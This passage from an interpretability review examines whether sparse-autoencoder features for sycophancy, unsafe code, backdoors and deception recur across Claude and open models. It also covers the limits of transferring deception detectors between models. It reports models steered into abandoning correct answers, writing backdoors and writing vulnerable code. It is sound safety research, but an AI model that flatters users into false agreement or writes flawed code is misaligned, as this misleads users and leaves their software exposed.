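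| Model | Gave up a correct answer: unsteered | Steered towards conversation | Steered towards continuation | Extra validation: unsteered | Steered towards conversation | Steered towards continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 75% | 85% | 74% | 50 | 81 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 72% | 75% | 67% | 50 | 62 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 58% | 56% | 61% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 48% | 52% | 29% | 7 | 7 | 6 |

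In the chat models, steering usually moved sycophancy in the expected direction. The change was statistically significant in that direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma and 54 of 60 for Llama, although ten of Llama's are duplicates because the same latent ranked first for two of the cues. In the base models, the counts were 0 of 32 and 4 of 32. Steering with random latents at the same layer and strength had no such effect.

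There are two reasons for caution about the size of these effects:

- The latent that raised Gemma's abandoned answers to 85% also lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 72% to 67%, so part of the effect could be general damage.
- Sun and colleagues chose the strength separately for each latent. It ranged from 1 to 7 in the base models and reached 70 in the chat version of Gemma, which could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of model.

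Steering the base and chat versions with the same latent, taken from the base model, moved the chat models' answer scores 1.3 to 5.2 points towards the sycophantic answer but moved the base models' scores by 0.1 at most. Chat training can therefore change a latent's effect even when the latent itself stays the same. A base-model latent and one in a proprietary chat model might also have different effects, even if they had the same activation pattern.

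Similar searches in two open models, Gemma and Llama, thus found latents with similar effects, although the dictionaries for the two chat models come from different makers. However, these are latents for being in a conversation, not for agreement. The closest candidate Anthropic has published is 1M/80091, which is active on dialogue and on a wide variety of prompts in Claude's chat format. When Templeton and colleagues set it to minus two times its maximum and asked Claude who it was, Claude called itself a person. They could check whether the same setting also makes Claude less likely to give in to a user who is wrong.

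Sun and colleagues also chose a latent to represent sycophancy itself, but they didn't interpret it. They took the latent that differed most between sycophantic and other replies. In one of the two datasets, the sycophantic reply was always "Yes", so the latent may represent that word. They also used late layers (25 in Gemma and 31 in Llama), where latents are often about the next token.

### Other ways of finding sycophancy latents

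*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) instead searched by label, using descriptions to select sycophancy-related latents from dictionaries for Qwen, Gemma and Llama. It then tracked those latents while the models reasoned. This is evidence that latents with the same label appear in all three model families. Because the study rescaled each latent's activation separately, its results don't show whether the latents are equally strong in the three models.

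*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) addresses false agreement more directly. The researchers wrote questions with and without a false belief held by the user, then trained a linear classifier on Gemma Scope latents from Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This contrast is useful for finding latents that track agreement, but a classifier that combines many latents doesn't by itself identify a single one to match with a latent in Claude.

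Running a steering vector for sycophancy through the SAE's encoder is a poor way to find the latents related to it. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) tested this method on vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The same two latents activated most strongly every time, even for a vector of zeros. The steering vectors' lengths fell outside the range of the model's ordinary activations, so the encoder's fixed offsets largely determined the result. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided this problem by comparing their sycophancy vector with decoder directions.

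Anthropic has published no Claude latent for agreeing with a false claim, so outsiders have nothing to match for the more harmful part of sycophancy. They could still test what the praise latent's counterparts track with four replies to a user's false claim: one that agrees, one that corrects the user, and a version of each with praise added. A praise latent should be active on both replies with praise, and an agreement latent on both replies that agree. A fifth reply that agrees with a true claim would show whether the agreement latent tracks any agreement or only agreement with false claims.

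### Claude's latents for unsafe code, backdoors and errors

Templeton and colleagues describe three latents related to code safety.

| Latent | What activates it | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/570621, unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities, and images of people bypassing security measures | Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow and a memory leak |
| 34M/1385669, backdoors | Discussions of backdoors, and images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a hidden USB drive | Claude wrote a backdoor |
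| 1M/1013764, code errors | Bugs and exceptions in several programming languages | Claude reported an error in correct code |

The images suggest that the first two latents represent something broader than programming, since a hidden camera resembles a software backdoor only in its purpose. Templeton and colleagues also cite a security-vulnerability feature that covers both flawed code and abstract discussion of flaws. Such a broad latent is less useful for detecting flawed code, because it could also be active on a comment explaining how the code avoids a flaw.

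Vulnerable code also differs from incorrect code, since a function with a security flaw often works normally until someone attacks it. The code-error latent activates mostly on visible failures, such as adding text to a number, although array overflows are both errors and vulnerabilities. The researchers suspect that Claude has many other latents for particular kinds of error.

In the backdoor example, Claude added helpful comments and gave a variable a name containing the word "backdoor". This fits a latent for the topic of backdoors better than one for secretly planting them, because a programmer hiding a backdoor wouldn't label it.

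The unsafe-code example also covers only raising Claude's unsafe-code latent. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which used a code-security direction found without an SAE, reports that steering a model towards vulnerable code is easier than steering it towards secure code. Lowering Claude's latent might therefore do much less than raising it.

### Vulnerable code in open models

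Fine-tuning on insecure code produced the broad misalignment described under persona features, but the latents behind that effect relate to personas and don't show how a model represents a flaw in code.

Open models have internal signals for code security. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs written by the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced the vulnerability rate by 26.9% on average over five types of flaw and made the code work more often. Steering also improved Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, using 2,500 pairs of its own. These results come from attention heads, so they don't show that either model's sparse autoencoder has a feature for unsafe code.

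Two studies do use SAEs. *SAGE* (2026) trains an SAE to detect vulnerabilities with models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and reports better results than its baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) feeds SAE latents from two models into lightweight classifiers, such as random forests, to find buggy Java functions. Both test whether a set of latents helps a detector, but matching Claude's latent requires knowing whether a particular latent is active on flawed code and inactive on the repaired version.

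There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind for Claude's unsafe-code latent and any latent in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or Qwen-Scope. There is therefore no good evidence for any of the four grades of recurrence in this family. If suitable latents exist, a search of the public labels could quickly establish the lowest grade, a shared label.

### How hard it is to tell a flaw from its fix

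A vulnerable function and its corrected version usually share almost all their text. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), three classifiers, one of them built on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, classified only 61% to 63% of functions correctly and labelled about 40% of the corrected functions as vulnerable. They had learned to recognise the kind of code in which flaws occur, but often couldn't tell whether a flaw had been fixed. A latent could also activate on corrected code and still have convincing top-activating passages.

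Linear classifiers on models' internal activations don't do much better. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) used them to predict whether generated code would work and be secure, and got an average AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of about 0.70 for each model. They did best on flaws where untrusted input reaches something sensitive, such as a database query. The standard fix for these is to insert a named check or transformation. They did worst on flaws fixed by changing a setting, such as the size of an encryption key.

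One explanation for this difference is that classifiers recognise the name of the check without representing the flaw. If so, a latent for input checks would also separate many vulnerable functions from their fixes, because it would be active on the fixed ones. Researchers could control for this by giving the check an uninformative name, or by putting it after the program has used the input.

A single latent may be unable to detect some flaws. For example, whether a copy operation is safe can depend on the relation between two sizes set in different parts of the program. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) argues that models encode vulnerability as this kind of relation, which limits how well linear classifiers can read it. Its data include 1,618 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C code from real projects. A latent's encoder computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, so it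 has much the same limitation. If the argument is right, Claude's unsafe-code latent may respond to code that looks dangerous rather than to the flaw itself.

### Why paired code is the better test

Pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions give researchers controlled inputs that sycophancy and deception lack. The two functions in a pair share a topic, programming language and style, so a difference in activation is more likely to come from the flaw or its fix. Researchers can run the same pairs through any open model and compare the highest activation in each function, so differences in tokenization don't matter.

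Pairs also expose false matches that ordinary similarity scores would miss. Suppose a latent for database code has the value 4 on every vulnerable function and on every fix, while a latent for unsafe code has the value 3 on the vulnerable functions and 0 on the fixes. Their co-activation similarity is 6/√(16 × 4.5), or about 0.71, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. But only one of them can tell the two versions apart. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating, for each pair p,

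Dⱼ(p) = fⱼ(vulnerable version) − fⱼ(fixed version)

and then correlating D across pairs for a latent from each model. The database latent has D = 0 on every pair, so it drops out of the comparison.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) provides a suitable score and a sensible baseline for testing a proposed vulnerability feature. The study trained linear classifiers on the activations of five open code models, using four types of Python flaw, and tested them on 147 vulnerabilities from a different collection. Each test paired a vulnerable function with its fix, and a classifier was right if it gave the vulnerable function the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. The study compared the classifiers with the best result from asking the same model directly. An SAE latent should beat the prompted model, and beat or at least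 come close to a linear classifier on the model's raw activations, before anyone calls it the model's vulnerability feature.

As with the matched speeches, some latents in a large dictionary will succeed by luck. If each of 131,072 latents were equally likely to be more active on either version, about one would be right on at least 100 of the 147 pairs, or 68%. The score on a second collection of code is therefore the one that matters.

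The effects of steering are easy to measure in this family too. Researchers can increase a latent's activation, have the model write a few hundred programs, and count the flaws with an analysis tool, using random latents as a control. Separate tests of whether the programs work would distinguish a latent that makes code insecure from one that makes code worse in general.

Anthropic could run the 147 pairs through Claude 3 Sonnet and publish the unsafe-code latent's highest activation on each function. Outsiders could use these 294 numbers to calculate D for each pair and look for a latent in an open model whose activation rises on the same flaws.

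## Why features might recur, and what follows if they do

Claude, GPT-4, Gemma, Llama and Qwen all learned by predicting the next token in large collections of web pages, books and code. They therefore all need to represent lies in order to predict novels and court reports.

The case for recurrence is weaker for features that fine-tuning creates, because companies reward different replies. The most model-exclusive latents in Jiralerspong and Bricken's work, such as those for refusal on copyright grounds and alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, come from fine-tuning.

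### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a much broader claim. They argue that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They give three reasons to expect convergence:

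- Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options.
- Larger models are more likely to get close to the best available representation, if there is one.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

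PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If "bridge" and "toll" each appear in 1% of passages and appear together in 0.1%, they co-occur ten times as often as they would by chance, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. Huh and colleagues show that certain contrastive learners, trained to tell co-occurring pairs from random ones, learn vectors whose dot products equal the PMI plus a constant. If images and text both record every event without loss, the PMI values are the same in both. An image model and a text model trained this way then have the same dot products, so their vectors are the same up to a rotation or reflection.

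Language models aren't contrastive learners, and captions lose most of what is in a picture, so the proof doesn't cover these models. The evidence is also modest. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and measured how much each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model overlapped with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance is about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment.

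"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also notes that researchers copy one another's designs and often aim for human-like systems, which could make models converge for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world. That would still be a reason to expect features to recur across Claude and Gemma.

### Challenges to the hypothesis in 2026

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways in which larger models can appear more similar when they are not. Some similarity measures give unrelated vectors a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which is higher by chance when the models have more layers.

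Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairing of images and captions and recomputing the scores. The correction reduced the correlation between centered kernel alignment, a measure of overall similarity, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

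Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute even that. With only 1,024 items to choose from, an input's ten nearest neighbours may be only the least unrelated ones, in which case the test measures agreement on broad categories. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Counting the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten kept the score stable, which fits the idea that the models share only broad categories. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, newer language models also did not follow the trend towards closer alignment with vision.

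None of this is evidence against recurrence between two language models. In the same enlarged collections, pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models from several families long captions of photographs and compared how each model arranged captions within a single category. The distances between captions had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across models. These results are better evidence on this question than anything in the original paper, though captions of photographs contain little deception or flattery.

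Two other papers object to the philosophical argument. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more common as models grow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the idea that this reveals an underlying reality. A detector could transfer between models whether their common structure came from the world or only from their training text.

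Other recent work examines how training affects the similarity between models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models of different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. It reports that a 109-million-parameter text encoder trained this way aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger, and calls next-token prediction an inefficient way to achieve alignment. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and objective determine which tests of similarity independently trained models reliably pass. Claude and Gemma were both trained on next-token prediction, but their later training as assistants differed.

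Even if two models arranged text identically, their latents might not match, because many latents in one dictionary have no match in another trained on the same model. The hypothesis makes recurrence plausible, but each apparent match still needs checking against less interesting explanations.

### Matches that come from the labelling model

If one language model labels both dictionaries, its labeling habits can make different latents appear to match. It might call both a latent for insults and a latent for villains' speeches "malicious persona", and a reader comparing the labels would count them as the same. Labels can also hide a match. For example, two teams gave the same Llama latent different descriptions.

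A second labelling model would expose some of these habits, but it may share others because it was trained on similar text. A better control is to test how well the label written for one model's latent predicts where the other model's latent is active, compared with a label for a neighbouring concept. If "malicious persona" predicts the second latent's activity no better than "rude language" does, the two latents match only in the wording of their labels.

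Ognev and colleagues came closest to this when they scored labels against the activations of all four models. The persona and deception studies don't appear to include such scoring. The problem affects the persona steering results less, because a latent's effect on the model's answers doesn't depend on its name, although a language model still has to grade the answers.

### Matches that come from the search

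Someone who searches 131,072 latents for a "deception" latent will probably find something that fits. Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layer also works for choosing the best latent. Suppose a Claude latent has no counterpart in an open dictionary, and its correlations with the open latents are independent and scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 16,384 correlations would still average about 0.20, and the best of 131,072 about 0.22. Real latents are active so rarely that their chance correlations are less well behaved, so it is safer to measure the chance level than to calculate it:

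1. Shuffle which passage in one model goes with which passage in the other, using the same shuffle for every latent.
2. Repeat the whole search and record the best score.
3. Do this 200 times, add the real score to the list, and sort the 201 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the 191st as the threshold.

A match would exceed the threshold by chance at most 5% of the time. Gröger and colleagues then rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. In the example, the threshold for 16,384 latents would be about 0.23, and a match of 0.50 would become (0.50 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23), or about 0.35. The shuffle has to move whole passages, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

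Lan and colleagues shuffled their pairs only after choosing them, so their control tests whether the chosen latents are arranged similarly in the two models, but not whether the choice itself produced high correlations.

Shuffling doesn't remove the bias from looking only for expected families, so researchers also need to run the same search for unrelated families, such as gardening. Vetter and colleagues used random latents to show that labels helped to find latents with an effect, but that doesn't address this bias. Nadaf's comparison of persona directions with style directions is closer to the right control, but it used only one model.

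### Matches that come from the text

An SAE might also find patterns in the text that don't depend on what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

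In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The labels scored near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which destroyed the link between a word and its activations.

Heap and colleagues suggest how an SAE could find features in a network with random weights. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions for properties of the text and z records the few that are active. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same properties are active but their directions have changed, so an SAE can find them again. Two untrained networks could therefore have latents that are active on the same words.

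The latents of random models do differ from those of trained ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose with depth. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A match between latents for "Tuesday" is therefore weak evidence that two models learned the same thing, while a match between latents for insincere praise, which can be expressed in almost any words, is much stronger evidence.

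Lan and colleagues controlled for this explanation for Pythia 70M by repeating the matching with a copy of one model with random weights, and hardly any pairs survived. But Heap and colleagues found that random models' label scores were well below those of trained models at that size, and that the gap narrowed in larger models. The control may therefore be easiest to pass at the size Lan and colleagues tested. The studies of persona, deception and sycophancy latents don't appear to have used it. Their steering results partly address this concern, since a random network produces no coherent answers to steer.

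*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomized the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs came close to fully trained ones on label scores and on a test of editing what the model knows (0.73 against 0.72). So neither a good label score nor a successful edit proves that training found the model's own features.

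The researchers designed that version after noticing that ordinary decoder directions also stay near their starting points. If two SAEs start from the same random weights, each direction ends at a cosine of 0.8 from its start, and the changes are otherwise unrelated, then corresponding directions in the two SAEs have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. This could produce false matches between models whose vectors have the same number of dimensions, unless each SAE has its own starting weights.

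### Matches that come from one model's outputs

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on replies written by another company's model, and web text now contains many chatbot replies. An open model may therefore have a latent for flattery by assistants because its training data contained flattery written by ChatGPT. The latent would really recur, but the finding wouldn't extend to a model that hadn't been trained on ChatGPT's output.

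One control is to look for the feature in a model whose training text predates ChatGPT. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia's training text from 2020, and both have public dictionaries. A latent for sarcastic villains in either would be hard to attribute to ChatGPT. Both models are small, though, so failing to find the latent would be less informative. A more direct test would be to train two copies of an open model that differ only in whether their fine-tuning data include another model's replies, and then compare how well each copy's features match that model's.

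None of the matching studies seems to have tried either.

### From recurrence to transfer

Outsiders care about recurrence largely because they hope to study an open model and draw conclusions about a proprietary one. The argument runs as follows:

1. The same feature family appears in both models.
2. It responds to the same inputs in both.
3. It has the same effect on behaviour in both.
4. Therefore a detector or intervention built on the open model's latents would work in the proprietary model.

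A detector depends mainly on the second premise and an intervention on the third. The four grades of recurrence support the premises unequally.

| Grade of evidence | Premise it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared label | 1, weakly | Whether the two latents are active on the same text |
| Shared activation pattern | 2, for the kinds of text tested | Whether either latent affects behaviour |
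| Shared effect | 3, for the prompts and strengths tested | When each latent is active without steering |
| Shared family structure | 1, strongly | Whether the families have the same effect |

For GPT-4o's toxic persona and its nearest counterpart in Gemma 3, there is evidence for the first and third premises but not for the second, which a detector needs. For a model's own deception, even the first premise lacks support.

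Suppose all three premises were true. The conclusion still wouldn't follow, because the detector works on the open model's activations, and someone would first have to fit a map from the proprietary model's space. If x_O is the open model's vector and x_C the proprietary model's vector for the same text, both written as rows, then

x_O = x_C P + b + e

where P and b are the fitted map and e is its error. A detector that computes w · x_O in the open model becomes

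w · x_O = (Pw) · x_C + w · b + w · e

The first two terms can be calculated from the proprietary model's activations, but the last can't. Only the part of the error along w matters, so a map's overall fit doesn't determine whether a particular detector will still work.

Suppose the detector reads 0 on honest replies and 2 on deceptive ones, and raises an alarm above 1. If w · e is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the detector misses 2.3% of deceptive replies and flags 2.3% of honest ones. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, it raises about 23 false alarms for every deceptive reply it catches.

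The published maps are imprecise enough to allow such errors. Ognev and colleagues used one model's latent values to reconstruct another's activations and explained 73% to 79% of the variance, in four small base models whose encoders and decoders had been trained together for that purpose. Chen and colleagues' map between two Gemma models transferred a steering vector for German almost perfectly and one for Greek hardly at all, so a map that works for one feature may fail for another. Lan and colleagues suggest that similar feature spaces might let steering vectors transfer between models, but they didn't test this.

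The detector also needs to be tested on the proprietary model. The developer would fit the map on ordinary text and chats, fix the detector and its alarm threshold, and then run it on replies whose honesty is known, such as the matched speeches. Scoring a mapped random latent in the same way would show how much of the score comes from the map. Comparing the detector with a classifier trained directly on the proprietary model's activations would show whether the transfer was worthwhile. To test an intervention, the developer would add the mapped direction, count how often behaviour changed, and check that the model's other abilities were not damaged.

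Outsiders have the most to gain from transfer, but they can't fit the map. The developer can fit the map but has less need for it, since it can search its own dictionary and train its own detectors. The open model may be most useful to the developer as a source of ideas about which latents to look for and which contrasting prompts expose them.

Outsiders can check a proprietary model's replies without a map between the two models by running the replies through an open model and applying the open model's detector. This works even if the proprietary model lacks the feature, so it doesn't test whether features recur. It can detect flattery or an obvious flaw in code, which are visible in the text. It is poorly suited to detecting deception, because the open model receives only the text, and whether a false reply is a lie or a mistake depends on what the proprietary model represented when it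 wrote the reply.
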